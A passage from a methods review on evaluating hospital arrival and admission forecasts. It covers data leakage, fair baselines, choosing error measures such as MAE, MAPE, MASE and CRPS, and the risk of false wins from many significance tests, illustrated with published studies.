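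In hospital forecasting, a common source of data leakage is a rolling average that includes the day being forecast. A seven-day average in Wednesday's row may include Wednesday's own arrivals, because many software functions include the current row by default. If that average is 152 and the six previous days add up to 900, Wednesday must have had 7 × 152 − 900 = 164 arrivals, and even a linear model will learn this calculation. The sign of this leakage is implausibly high accuracy in a model that relies mainly on one rolling average.

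A subtler version occurs when the horizon is seven days but the averages run up to the day before the forecast day. Saturday's forecast, supposedly made the previous Sunday night, then uses counts up to Friday. The telltale sign is an error that does not grow with the horizon. Huang and colleagues calculated their averages from prior days only, and Alenezi and colleagues verified that the lagged inputs among their 183 variables used only past data. But Huang and colleagues also used the previous day's count as an input. In a seven-day forecast, that count is available only for the first day, and their methods section does not explain what the models used for the other six.

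Researchers can also leak information when they scale or decompose the whole series before splitting it. A hospital that rescales its counts to run from 0 to 1, using the highest day in the full record, gives the model information about how high next winter's peak will be. Decomposition, which separates a series into slow and fast components, can do much more damage, because the slow component on any day depends on the days that follow. Hewamalage and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated random walk, a series for which repeating the last value is the best possible forecast. Over 50 origins and a 20-step horizon, repeating the last value had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 3.46. A model that decomposed the series afresh at each origin scored 5.65, but the same model scored 3.12 when they decomposed the full series first. In a hospital paper, the sign of this leak is a mediocre model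 that becomes excellent after decomposition, with no statement that the researchers repeated the decomposition at each origin.

A model may predict Thursday's arrivals from Thursday's recorded temperature, which is in the historical file but would not be known on Sunday, when the forecast is made. This is easy to overlook, but readers can spot it when a paper lists weather among the inputs and names only a weather station's records as the source. Di Domenico and colleagues handled the problem well by testing their model on the recorded temperatures of summer 2022 and then on the temperature forecasts for that summer. The errors were similar, although the team had archived forecasts for only that summer.

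Choosing lags or settings by their error on the test period lets information from that period into the model. Suppose the invented hospital's analysts try 40 versions of their network on the 84 test days. All 40 have the same long-run MAE as SARIMA, 11.1, and chance spreads their measured MAEs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest measured MAE will be about 10.7 on average, which beats SARIMA by more than the 0.3 the analysts reported for their network, although no version is really better. A paper may have this problem if it reports carefully tuned settings but describes only a training set and a test set.

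Early stopping can cause the same problem. A neural network passes through its training data many times, and after a while its error on new data begins to rise as it fits the noise. Programmers therefore stop training when the error on held-out data no longer falls. If the held-out data are the test period, the stopping point is chosen to give a low test error. A paper that uses early stopping with only a training and a test period may have this problem.

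Leakage can make a forecasting model look more accurate than it is. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) trained an LSTM on 1,462 daily temperatures. They cut the series into input windows either before or after dividing it into training and test data. Cutting first lets windows straddle the boundary between the two, and the table gives the resulting reduction in RMSE.

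| Test design | One step ahead | Two steps ahead | Three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, then test | 0.2% | −2.5% | 2.6% |
| Training, validation, then test | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Ten consecutive folds | 3.7% | 19.3% | 20.5% |

In ten-fold cross-validation with forecasts three steps ahead, leakage alone produced an apparent improvement as large as the 20% that the invented hospital's analysts claim. Leakage had little effect on the chronological splits because only a few windows straddle a single boundary. These results come from one temperature series, so the exact percentages may not carry over to hospital counts. Some comparisons also used early stopping without a validation set, and it is unclear from the paper which data were used to decide when to stop.

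Pretrained models carry a newer risk that their training data already include the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compared versions of Moirai, a pretrained forecaster, with and without such overlap. Leaking just 0.1% of the held-out evaluation data lowered the mean absolute percentage error by an average of 15 percentage points at medium horizons, and by 34 points across all horizons for the largest model. Percentage errors become very large when actual values are near zero, so a few series may account for much of this reduction. Private hospital records are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but public influenza or admissions data could well be. Testing on months recorded after the model's release rules out this overlap, as does a live test like that of Poursoltan and colleagues.

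One check catches most of these faults. The analyst picks a forecast origin, replaces every later value in the data with nonsense, and reruns the entire program, including scaling, tuning and training, with the same random seed. If the forecast from that origin changes, information from the future is reaching the model.

### Twelve months at two elephant hospitals

In *Time-series analysis for forecasting monthly workload at two elephant hospitals in Thailand*, Kosaruk, Punyapornwithaya and colleagues (2025) used two short series, with 60 monthly values from the National Elephant Institute's hospital in the north and 108 from a government hospital in Surin, in the northeast. They trained six models on the data up to December 2023 and tested them on the 12 months of 2024, with no rolling origin. Exponential smoothing forecast best in the north, and a small neural network forecast best in Surin.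 They attribute this to the stable caseload at the northern hospital and the irregular caseload at Surin.

Exponential smoothing and SARIMA nearly tied on the northern series, with MAEs of 0.160 and 0.167 cases a month, a difference of less than a tenth of a case over the whole year. Prophet had a lower RMSE than exponential smoothing (0.351 against 0.368), although the paper describes exponential smoothing as best on all measures. The monthly values in the series run from 28 to 31 with a mean of 30.43, and the forecasts for 2025 are lowest in February. These values almost exactly match the number of days in each month, so the models may have been forecasting month length rather than cases.

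The gap was larger in Surin, where the hospital averages 18.7 cases a month. The neural network's MAE was 9.8 cases, 19% lower than the next best model's 12.1. But the network had the highest error of the six models on the 96 training months. In 2024 it roughly matched the naive forecast that the study used as its benchmark, and the other five did worse than that forecast. Caseloads had surged in 2022, when elephants came home from closed tourist camps, and then declined, so a single test year may have favoured whichever model's forecasts happened to fall at the right speed.

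The researchers also used 2024 both to choose the best model at each hospital and to report its accuracy, so its reported accuracy is probably too high. They then retrained the chosen model on the full record before forecasting 2025, which is sound practice. Surin's nine years of data would have allowed three successive test years, each with at least six years of training data before it.

### Three test years in Shaanxi

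Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three test years in *Assessing the performance of time series prediction models for hemorrhagic fever*. They forecast monthly cases of the rodent-borne disease one month ahead in four cities in Shaanxi, China, using records that began in 2005. They compared SARIMA and an LSTM, each with and without environmental inputs such as rainfall and soil moisture.

The first analysis trained on data from 2005–2022 and tested on 2023. The second repeated this with 2021, 2022 and 2023 as successive test years and an expanding training window. For 2021 and 2022, it redid the screening of 14 environmental variables, the choice of time lags and the search for network settings, using only data from before the test year. It also excluded environmental readings from the month being forecast, because a real forecaster would not have them. The 2023 test kept the variables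 and settings from the first analysis, which had also been chosen using only data from before 2023.

Rerunning the variable selection showed that it could be unstable. For Weinan in 2021, no environmental variable passed the screening, so the model with environmental inputs became plain SARIMA. In Baoji and Xianyang, the 2022 selection matched the original exactly. Screening the variables once on the full record, including 2021, and then testing on 2021 would have hidden the Weinan result.

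The extra years also changed the winners. The table shows the RMSE, in cases a month, for the two models without environmental inputs.

| City | SARIMA, 2023 only | LSTM, 2023 only | SARIMA, mean of 2021–2023 | LSTM, mean of 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xianyang | 5.6 | 10.0 | 18.9 | 12.7 |
| Weinan | 7.6 | 10.8 | 34.2 | 22.3 |

In both cities, SARIMA had the lowest error of the four models in 2023, but the LSTM had the lowest error over all three test years. The rankings differ because 2023 was a quiet year with a regular seasonal pattern, whereas 2021 brought a large outbreak. In Weinan, SARIMA's error fell from 35.4 in 2022 to 7.6 in 2023. The three-year ranking is still tentative, since none of the differences Fan and colleagues tested was statistically significant and the three test years include only one large outbreak.

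## Choosing baselines and tuning them fairly

In the invented example, the network's MAE was 20% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's but only 0.3 patients a day lower than SARIMA's. Both figures are correct, but the network would look far better in an abstract that gave only the first. The analysts should therefore choose their baselines before they see any test errors, and put as much work into them as into the network.

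### Four baselines for a hospital study

The most useful baseline for a manager is the method the hospital uses now, because the manager has to decide whether to replace it. If that method is a spreadsheet, the analysts can rerun it at every forecast origin in the test period. They can't do this with a senior nurse's judgement, because the nurse remembers what happened, so they would have to collect the nurse's forecasts for several months before making the comparison.

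The seasonal naive forecast needs no fitting. With *T* for the last day of data, *h* for the horizon and *m* for the length of the season, it is

ŷ(T + h) = y(T + h − m), for h no larger than m

For daily arrivals *m* is 7, so next Wednesday's forecast is last Wednesday's count. For hourly arrivals *m* is 168, the number of hours in a week, and for monthly counts it is 12. For horizons longer than *m*, the forecast is the most recent recorded value from the same point in the season.

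The seasonal naive forecast is easy to beat. Suppose arrivals follow a fixed weekly pattern plus independent random variation with standard deviation σ. The forecast's error includes random variation from both last week and this week, so its standard deviation is √2 × σ, or 1.41σ. Averaging the same weekday over the past four weeks reduces this to √(1 + 1/4) × σ, or 1.12σ, which is 21% lower. The analysts' 20% improvement could therefore come from averaging alone, though in practice averaging helps less because arrivals drift. Each holiday also causes two errors in the seasonal naive forecast. If a holiday Monday brings 130 patients instead of the usual 170, the forecast is 40 too high that day and 40 too low the following Monday.

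Exponential smoothing and SARIMA average over past weeks and adjust to drift, which makes them much stronger baselines, provided the analysts set the season to seven days and account for holidays. Unlike SARIMAX, standard exponential smoothing can't take holidays as an input, but analysts can replace each past holiday's count with a typical one for that weekday and adjust the forecasts for future holidays separately. How analysts handle holidays can decide a close comparison. The network's lead of 0.3 patients a day over SARIMA adds up to about 25 patients over 84 days. If only the network has a holiday input, one Christmas Day on which SARIMA's error is 25 patients larger would account for the whole lead.

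The fourth baseline is a regression on calendar variables:

forecast = constant + weekday effect + month effect + holiday effect

A calendar-only baseline uses no recent counts, so it can't adjust to an influenza wave, but it can forecast months ahead. Comparing its error with a complex model's shows how much of that model's accuracy comes from the calendar alone. With three years of data, the estimate for January comes from only three Januaries, so a smooth yearly curve may work better than twelve separate monthly estimates.

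### Baselines that ignore the weekday

A baseline without a weekly pattern makes almost any model with a weekday input look good. Suppose the invented hospital averages 170 arrivals on Mondays, 150 from Tuesday to Friday and 140 on weekend days, or 150 a day overall, and each day's count varies around its average with a standard deviation of 13. A model with the right average for each weekday would have an MAE of 10.4, compared with 12.7 for a baseline that always forecasts 150. The 18% difference comes entirely from the weekday pattern, so a table of weekday averages would do as well as a deep network.

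A weaker version of this problem affects one of the best-known results in the field. *Forecasting emergency department occupancy with advanced machine learning models and multivariable input* (Tuominen, Pulkkinen and colleagues, 2023) forecasts the number of patients in a Finnish emergency department for each of the next 24 hours, using 21,600 hours of data and testing on the final year. ARIMA had an MAE of 7.78 patients. LightGBM had 6.66 using past occupancy alone and 6.63 using 167 other variables as well, 14% and 15% lower than ARIMA. N-BEATS, a neural network designed for forecasting, had 6.98, 10% lower than ARIMA.

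ARIMA used only the previous 168 hours of data and a 24-hour season. Those 168 hours contain each weekday once, which is not enough to distinguish a typical Sunday from an unusually quiet one. The machine-learning models trained on 12,840 hours, or about 76 weeks. LightGBM is probably better than this ARIMA, since it was consistently ahead across the months of a full-year test. Its lead would probably be smaller over a SARIMA with a weekly season, fitted to the full record.

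Alenezi and colleagues used a similar baseline in their Madinah study. Their exponential smoothing had a 24-hour season and no calendar inputs, while the machine-learning models' inputs included the weekday and holidays. Unsurprisingly, all four machine-learning models were significantly better. They also beat a seasonal naive forecast with the correct 168-hour season, but that comparison was still uneven because each machine-learning forecast used the counts from the three hours just before it, whereas the seasonal naive forecast could have been made a week in advance.

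### Equal treatment for every model

A fair comparison gives every model the same information, forecast origins, horizons and tuning effort. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) reran several neural networks on four public datasets, with and without calendar inputs. The original iTransformer network used calendar inputs, but the original PatchTST network did not. On solar power data, these original versions had mean squared errors of 0.197 and 0.225, so iTransformer appeared to be 12% better. With calendar inputs, PatchTST's error fell to 0.196 and the advantage disappeared.

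Papers also often leave out whether a model shares its parameters across series. A hospital with ten wards could fit one model to all of them, ten separate models, or a shared model with a few parameters for each ward. When Moretti and colleagues added series-specific parameters to iTransformer, its error fell by 10% on electricity use and rose by 6% on road traffic. If a paper compares a shared model with separate ones, a gain that seems to come from the network's design may therefore come from the sharing.

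Moretti and colleagues also advise against comparing new results with numbers copied from earlier papers unless the test conditions were identical. In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) reran SparseTSF, a very small forecasting model, on public electricity-transformer data. At the longest horizon, its mean squared error was 0.383, while the published figure was 0.307.

Separating the effects of a system's parts matters when a paper concludes that a type of model is better, because a hospital might then replace its SARIMA when it only needed to add a holiday input. A hospital choosing between two finished products can compare them as they are, since it may care only about the accuracy of the whole system. Moretti and colleagues accept that competitions between whole systems have driven progress elsewhere, for example in image recognition.

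Refitting schedules can also differ between models. A preprint of the Finnish study, Tuominen, Pulkkinen and colleagues' *Forecasting Emergency Department Crowding with Advanced Machine Learning Models and Multivariable Input* (2023), is the source of the 9% gain for LightGBM and 11% for N-BEATS that Alenezi and colleagues cite. In the preprint, the team trained the machine-learning models once, without refitting. LightGBM with all the extra variables was only 2% better than ARIMA, a difference that was not significant. In the published version, with monthly refits, LightGBM was 15% better than ARIMA and came first, while ARIMA's error barely changed. The team also changed the variables and the handling of missing data, so refitting may not explain all of LightGBM's improvement.

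Equal tuning effort is hard to define because SARIMA has a handful of settings and a neural network may have dozens. A workable rule is to allow each method the same number of combinations of settings or the same computing time, choose among the combinations on the same validation period, and report how many were tried for each method. The choices that matter most for a baseline are usually the season length, the amount of history and the treatment of holidays. An automatic search for SARIMA's settings will not correct a wrong season length.

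Under-tuning the complex model is just as unfair as under-tuning the baseline. Tabesh, AbbaszadehMozaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the forecast accuracy of the daily number of patients arrivals*, compared six methods at a hospital in Mashhad, Iran. They took their LSTM's settings from ranges common in the literature and refined them with a few preliminary experiments. The LSTM came last, with a root mean squared error of 55.5 patients against 35.0 for a regression on calendar and weather variables. Because the LSTM was tuned so little, this result is weak evidence against LSTMs.

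### What comparisons on hospital data have found

Two more studies tested pretrained models. Yen, Wu and colleagues (2025) forecast daily emergency visits seven days ahead at six hospitals in Taiwan (*Pre-trained large language models outperform statistics and machine learning forecasting visits*). Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) forecast influenza hospitalizations one to four weeks ahead in ten US regions (*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*). The table compares the design and main result of five studies.

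| Study | Data | Simple baselines | Main result | Significance test between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuominen and colleagues | 21,600 hours, one department | Seasonal naive, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, all limited to the past week | LightGBM 14–15% and N-BEATS 10% better than ARIMA | Yes, but treating hourly errors as independent |
| Porto and Fogliatto | 1,096 days at each of 11 departments | Penalized linear regression | XGBoost or a small neural network best at nine of 11 | No |
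| Yen and colleagues | Daily visits 2007–2022, six hospitals | SARIMAX and Prophet | Pretrained language model 7.59% average error, LightGBM 8.08% | Separate confidence intervals only |
| Tabesh and colleagues | 1,092 days, one department | ARIMAX, calendar and weather regression | Hybrid model MAE 28.3, regression 28.7 | No |
| Jafari and colleagues | About three years of weekly data, ten regions | None for hospitalizations | Very small LSTM best of the models using hospitalizations alone | No |

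Porto and Fogliatto's study, in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, tuned its six machine-learning methods evenly, trying 25 candidate settings for each. But it included neither a seasonal naive forecast nor SARIMA, and it claimed to outperform earlier work by comparing its percentage errors with those published for other hospitals. Percentage errors depend heavily on a hospital's size. If daily arrivals follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random counts, even a forecaster who knew each day's true average would be off by about 13% at the study's smallest department, with 36 arrivals a day, and by about 5% at its largest, with 268. The errors of the study's best models cover nearly the same range, so most of the differences between hospitals could reflect size rather than model quality.

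The Mashhad study did include a simple regression, which nearly matched the best model, a hybrid. The hybrid's MAE was 0.3 patients lower on a single test block of 84 days, the same length as in the invented example, when arrivals averaged 585 a day. The abstract gives the regression a symmetric percentage error of 4.62, below the hybrid's 5.18, but the regression's errors for the three 28-day periods in the results average about 5.5, so the 4.62 is probably a mistake.

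The hybrid's forecast is the average of an ARIMAX forecast and a neural network forecast. In this test the two had average errors of −16.4 and 22.1 patients, so averaging them cancelled most of the bias and left an average error of 2.85. In another season both could be wrong in the same direction. A Diebold–Mariano test normally compares two models' errors, but the study used it to compare each model's forecasts with the actual counts. The test found no clear sign that the hybrid's forecasts were too high or too low on average, which is not evidence that the hybrid beat the regression. Tabesh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is strong evidence that hybrid models are superior.

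Jafari and colleagues gave their "TinyLSTM" only a few recurrent units because the hospitalization record was so short. Its mean squared error on normalized data was 0.00262, compared with 0.00320 for the next best model that used hospitalizations alone and 0.00329 for a larger LSTM. This supports using small networks on short records, but the hospitalization comparison had no naive or statistical baseline. Repeating the last known value, which beat a statistical model in the earlier influenza study, might have beaten some of these networks too. The data also cover three seasons, which leaves at most about one for testing.

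### Simple methods or pretrained models for short series

Simple methods have few parameters to estimate, so their accuracy should fall least when data are scarce. Several hospital results fit this view. Ridge regression had the lowest error in Madinah, and Alenezi and colleagues cite work by Vollmer and colleagues at two London hospitals in which generalized linear models often matched or beat more complex methods. In contrast, Porto and Fogliatto reviewed 33 studies and found that machine learning beat time-series and regression models in 75% of them. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the baselines were, and it could be too high if researchers are less likely to publish a new model that loses.

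Saqur and colleagues make a broader case for simple methods. In 96-hour forecasts of hourly electricity-transformer data, plain autoregression had a mean squared error of 0.358, compared with 0.460 for PatchTST and 0.421 for the pretrained TimesFM, which had no local training. Newer models did slightly better on some of the study's other datasets. The electricity data cover more than 17,000 hours and have strong, regular cycles, so the result is better evidence for using simple methods on regular series than on short ones. Saqur and colleagues also took many of the competing results from other papers, a practice Moretti and colleagues warn against.

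Pretrained models can forecast without local fitting. In Taiwan, the pretrained language model did best overall, but its confidence interval (7.20–7.99%) overlaps LightGBM's (7.67–8.50%). Its lead was wider during the pandemic, at 9.03% against 10.60%. Before the pandemic, the neural network TiDE (5.89%) and Prophet (6.80%) did best. The locally trained models' training data ended in 2017, so they were at a disadvantage during the pandemic unless the team refitted them. The hospitals had 11 years of training data, so the study did not test short records.

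Jafari and colleagues also forecast the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, using about twenty years of weekly data. One week ahead, Chronos, a family of pretrained forecasters used without local training, did about as well as ARIMA (0.151 for its best version against 0.145, where lower is better). Averaged over one to four weeks, its best version did much better than ARIMA (0.683 against 0.962). But PatchTST scored 0.439 when trained only on the local data, and 0.412 when first pretrained on hospitalizations. Pretraining therefore worked best when combined with local training.

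"Pretrained" also covers models that forecast very poorly without local training. TimeLLM, which adapts a text model to forecasting, had a one-week error of 10.4 before local training and 0.34 after it. On the short hospitalization record, the lowest error, 0.00224, came from a mixture of pretrained models that also used the influenza-like illness series. That was only about 5% below the error of the tiny LSTM with the same extra series, and Jafari and colleagues had developed the mixture themselves.

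The influenza results may also reflect overlap between pretraining and test data, since those series are public. The 11 emergency department records that Porto and Fogliatto used are public too, so they would be a poor test of a pretrained model. The Taiwanese records are private, but a language model could still have learned about the timing of pandemic waves from text.

The evidence does not justify assuming that either approach will be more accurate on a short hospital series. Results for TimesFM at San Diego were also mixed. A pretrained model is easy to test because it needs no local training, so it makes a sensible fifth baseline, provided the test period falls after the model's release. If it matched the invented network's MAE of 10.8, the hospital would have little reason to train and maintain its own network.

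## Choosing error measures, and reading several at once

The invented hospital's analysts wrote that their network was "best on every metric". They computed every metric from the same 84 daily errors, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Some metrics always rank models in the same order, while others can rank them differently. The analysts should choose the measure that suits the hospital's decision before seeing any results.

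### What the measures calculate

The examples below reuse the three days on which a model forecast 150 patients each day and 142, 155 and 161 arrived, which gave an MAE of 8. In the formulas, *e* is the error *y* − *ŷ* on one day.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large misses extra weight by squaring each error before averaging:

RMSE = √( (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n )

For the three days, the RMSE is √70, or about 8.4 patients. It is never smaller than the MAE, and the gap between them widens when a few errors are much larger than the rest.

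The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by that day's actual count:

MAPE = 100 × ( |e₁|/y₁ + |e₂|/y₂ + … + |eₙ|/yₙ ) / n

The result here is 5.2%. Symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, divides by the average of the forecast and the actual count instead, which gives 5.3%:

sMAPE = 200 × ( |e₁|/(y₁ + ŷ₁) + … + |eₙ|/(yₙ + ŷₙ) ) / n

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares a model's errors with those of a naive forecast on the training data:

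MASE = MAE on the test period / MAE of the naive forecast on the training data

If the seasonal naive forecast had an MAE of 13.5 on the training data, the three-day MASE would be 8/13.5, or 0.59. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2005) proposed the MASE as the standard measure for comparing accuracy across several series, because many older measures fail in common situations. The MASE works on series that contain zeros, and it has no units, so a hospital can average it over wards of different sizes.

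Readers of a MASE need to know which naive forecast the researchers used. With the weekday pattern from the previous section, repeating yesterday's count would have an MAE of about 18, and repeating last week's about 15. A model with an MAE of 11 would have a MASE of 0.60 or 0.75, depending on the choice. The training data also matter, because if they include the erratic counts of a pandemic, the naive forecast's error is unusually large and every later model looks better than it should.

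R-squared, or R², compares the squared errors with the variation in the test data, where *ȳ* is the average count over the test period:

R² = 1 − (e₁² + … + eₙ²) / ( (y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (yₙ − ȳ)² )

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1. The three-day example has an R² of −0.11 because forecasting the three days' average, 152.7, for every day would have produced a smaller total squared error. Nobody could have known that average beforehand, however.

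A high R² may only mean that the series changes slowly. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that it can be close to 1 on a random walk, which has no predictable pattern. Counts of occupied beds behave a little like a random walk. If the counts on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.95, using yesterday's count as today's forecast gives an R² of about 0.90. Some papers instead report the squared correlation between forecasts and actual counts as R², and a forecast that was exactly 30 patients too low every day would score a perfect 1 on that version.

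### The forecast with the lowest expected error

Suppose a small ward admits either one or three patients each day, with equal probability. The table gives the expected error of three constant forecasts.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 100% | 50% |

If a ward is equally likely to receive one or three patients a day, always forecasting one patient gives a MAPE of 33%, the average of 0% (when one comes) and 67% (when three come). Always forecasting two gives a MAPE of 67%, the average of 100% and 33%. A manager who chose the forecast with the lowest MAPE would staff the ward for one patient a day, which is half the capacity needed on average.

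In general, the forecast with the lowest expected RMSE is the mean of the possible outcomes, here 2. The forecast with the lowest expected MAE is the median. In this ward, any number from 1 to 3 is a median, so the MAE can't separate the three forecasts. The forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is usually below both the mean and the median, because dividing by the actual count gives extra weight to days with few patients. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, noted that this bias arises because a forecast that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%, while the percentage error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. There is no similarly simple rule for the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE, and the measure isn't symmetric, although the "s" stands for "symmetric". If 100 patients arrive, its value is 9.5% for a forecast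 of 110 and 10.5% for a forecast of 90.

The problem is worse when counts are small. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, the forecast with the lowest MAPE is about one patient below the average. That difference is trivial for a department with 150 arrivals a day, but for a ward that averages four admissions, the best forecast by MAPE is three, which is a quarter too low.

Many wards also have days with no admissions, when the MAPE requires a division by zero. The Australian neurology ward averaged 0.68 emergency admissions a day, so about half its days would have none if the counts were Poisson. The MAE can also mislead on such a ward, because the forecast with the lowest expected MAE is the median, which would be zero. Forecasting no patients every day would miss every patient, yet its expected MAE would be 0.68, slightly lower than the 0.69 of a forecast equal to the true average.

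The MAPE has a milder version of the same problem with hourly forecasts. An error of two patients at four in the morning, when four arrive, is 50%, while an error of five at eleven o'clock, when 20 arrive, is 25%. The model with the lower MAPE may just be the better one at night, when the department has spare capacity. A hospital that wants a percentage can divide the MAE by the average actual count. For the invented network this is 10.8/150, or 7.2%.

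Researchers can also make a comparison unfair through their choice of loss, the error that training minimises. A model trained on absolute errors learns to predict the median, and one trained on squared errors learns to predict the mean. Hewamalage and colleagues describe researchers who rank models by MAE after training only their own model on absolute errors.

Forecasters disagree about whether each error measure needs its own forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues cite Kolassa, who argues that it does, and that scoring one forecast on many measures therefore makes little sense. They also cite experiments by Koutsandreas and colleagues, in which the same methods scored best on most measures when samples were large, and a mismatch between the training loss and the final measure hardly affected accuracy. Such a mismatch probably matters little for a busy emergency department, where daily arrivals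 are roughly symmetric around their average and the mean and median are nearly equal. On a small ward the mean and median can be far apart, and Kolassa's objection applies.

### Matching the measure to the decision

The MAE suits hospital decisions where the harm from an error is roughly proportional to its size. If a department rosters staff in proportion to expected arrivals and can move people between areas, an error of ten patients is about twice as bad as an error of five. If the department can absorb small errors but has to divert ambulances after a large one, the RMSE is a better choice.

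For an annual staffing budget or a monthly order of supplies, errors in opposite directions largely cancel, so the relevant measure is the mean error, the average of *e* with its sign kept. A model can have a good MAE and still forecast too low on most days, so Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking this bias separately.

Being short of nurses is often worse than having one too many. Suppose the invented hospital's managers judge that each patient above the planned number is three times as bad as each unused place. They should then plan for the count that arrivals will stay below on 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of days. If the forecast average is 150 and the standard deviation is 13, that count is 159. Planning for 159 has an expected MAE of 12.8, which is 23% worse than the 10.4 for planning for 150, but its expected error is 20% lower under the managers' weighting.

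Analysts can measure this directly with the pinball loss, which charges different amounts for the two directions. For a planned level *q* and a target share *τ* (here 0.75), the loss on one day is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

The cost ratio is a judgement, and nurse managers may find three to one hard to defend. A ratio of two to one would give a plan for 156 patients, so in this example the plan isn't very sensitive to the ratio.

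Some models forecast a probability for each possible count. The usual measure for these is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = sum over every count k of ( P(arrivals ≤ k) − I(k) )², where I(k) is 1 if the actual count was k or fewer, and 0 otherwise

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is measured in patients, and lower is better. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it equals the absolute error. Unlike the mean absolute error (MAE), it gets worse when the forecast range is too narrow. Suppose arrivals vary around 150 with a standard deviation of 13. A forecast with the right average and standard deviation has an expected CRPS of 7.3, while one with the right average but a standard deviation of only 4 has an expected CRPS of 8.6. Both have the same MAE. The difference matters to a hospital that opens extra beds when the predicted chance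 of a full ward passes some limit, because it needs those probabilities to be right.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, argue that forecasting research has developed a "metric monoculture", in which researchers compete for tiny reductions in the MAE and mean squared error on a few public datasets. They recommend scaled errors such as the MASE, probabilistic measures such as the CRPS, and checks on whether a forecast helps with an actual decision. They also suggest examining errors one window at a time as well as on average. They support this advice with argument, not an experiment, but it fits hospitals well. Their view that large errors around an abrupt change may reflect an irregularity in the data instead of a weak model is fair to the model, but it suits hospitals badly because they most need forecasts during abrupt surges.

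### Sixty counties in Pennsylvania

The choice of measure matters in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (Makkuni and Joshi, 2026). Makkuni and Joshi forecast the number of patients in hospital with COVID-19 in 60 Pennsylvania counties, one week ahead, from the previous eight weekly values. They compared simple methods with a large language model (LLM) that received the past values as text. They also tested ARX, a regression on last week's value and outside signals such as intensive-care beds and internet searches for loss of smell, and their own HybridARX, which uses the LLM to forecast those signals first. The table gives the MAPE for counties with low, medium and high numbers of patients, and the average signed percentage error, which is negative when forecasts were too low on average.

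| Method | MAPE, low | MAPE, middle | MAPE, high | Signed error, all counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 23.8% | 22.7% | 17.9% | +0.7% |
| Exponential smoothing | 26.5% | 22.5% | 15.5% | −3.4% |
| LLM alone | 25.4% | 22.6% | 19.6% | +0.6% |
| HybridARX | 31.2% | 24.9% | 18.8% | +0.7% |
| ARX | 35.7% | 31.2% | 26.1% | +5.5% |

Repeating the last value was best in the low-count counties, almost level with the best in the middle group and second in the high group. HybridARX improved on ARX, as Makkuni and Joshi emphasise, but its MAPE was higher than that of repeating the last value in all three groups.

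The naive method probably succeeded in part because each weekly value is the average of the previous 14 days, so next week's value shares seven of its 14 days with this week's. The MAPE was also highest where counts were lowest, as expected, because it divides each error by the true value. Makkuni and Joshi limited this effect by dividing by 1 whenever the true value was below 1.

A planner might still reject the methods with the best MAPE. Exponential smoothing had the lowest MAPE in the middle and high groups, but its forecasts there were on average 4.4% and 5.4% too low, and the MAPE penalizes forecasts that are too low less than forecasts that are too high. Repeating the last value always predicts no change, so it can never warn of a surge. Makkuni and Joshi checked the timing of the other methods by comparing weekly changes in the forecasts with weekly changes in the actual numbers,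 and found that most forecasts lagged by about a week. The MAPE does not measure timing, so a method that follows each wave a week late can score well on it.

The paper reports a standard deviation with each MAPE, such as 23.8 ± 4.0, and marks methods whose ranges overlap with the best method's. These ranges show how much the error varies between counties and are not confidence intervals. Taking the difference in error between two methods within each county would be more informative.

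### One set of errors, several measures

The analysts claim their network is "best on every metric", meaning MAE, RMSE, MAPE and R². All four come from the same forecasts for the same days, so a lucky forecast for one chaotic Monday would improve all of them.

Some error measures always rank models the same way. The denominator of R² depends only on the actual counts, so it is the same for every model, and the model with the lowest RMSE always has the highest R². The MASE is the MAE divided by a constant, so those two also give identical rankings. The MAPE can rank models differently from the MAE, but where counts stay between about 130 and 170 it is close to the MAE divided by 150. A paper that reports wins on MAE, MASE, RMSE, R² and MAPE has at most three separate rankings, and in a busy department they will usually agree.

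Additional measures are more useful when they disagree. Suppose one model is wrong by 10 patients on each of seven days, and another is wrong by 7 on six days and by 25 on the last. The second model has the lower MAE (9.6 against 10) but the higher RMSE (11.5 against 10). A manager needs both measures to see that the second model is usually closer but occasionally much further off. Hewamalage and colleagues describe scoring the same forecasts on several measures as a sanity check, which is a reasonable way to use them.

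### Twenty tests and one false win

Many papers add a significance test to each comparison, usually at the 5% level, which means that a test of two equally good models wrongly declares a difference one time in 20. Five measures at four horizons make 20 tests. If the tests were independent and neither model were better, the chance of at least one false win would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The tests in a forecasting paper are not independent, which lowers this figure. With MAE, RMSE, MAPE, MASE and R² as the five measures, two repeat others, leaving 12 distinct tests. If those 12 were independent, the chance of at least one false win would be 46%. But they are correlated, because a bad week for the model affects several measures and horizons at once. If all 20 test statistics had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the chance would be about 22%, and if they were perfectly correlated, it would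 be 5%.

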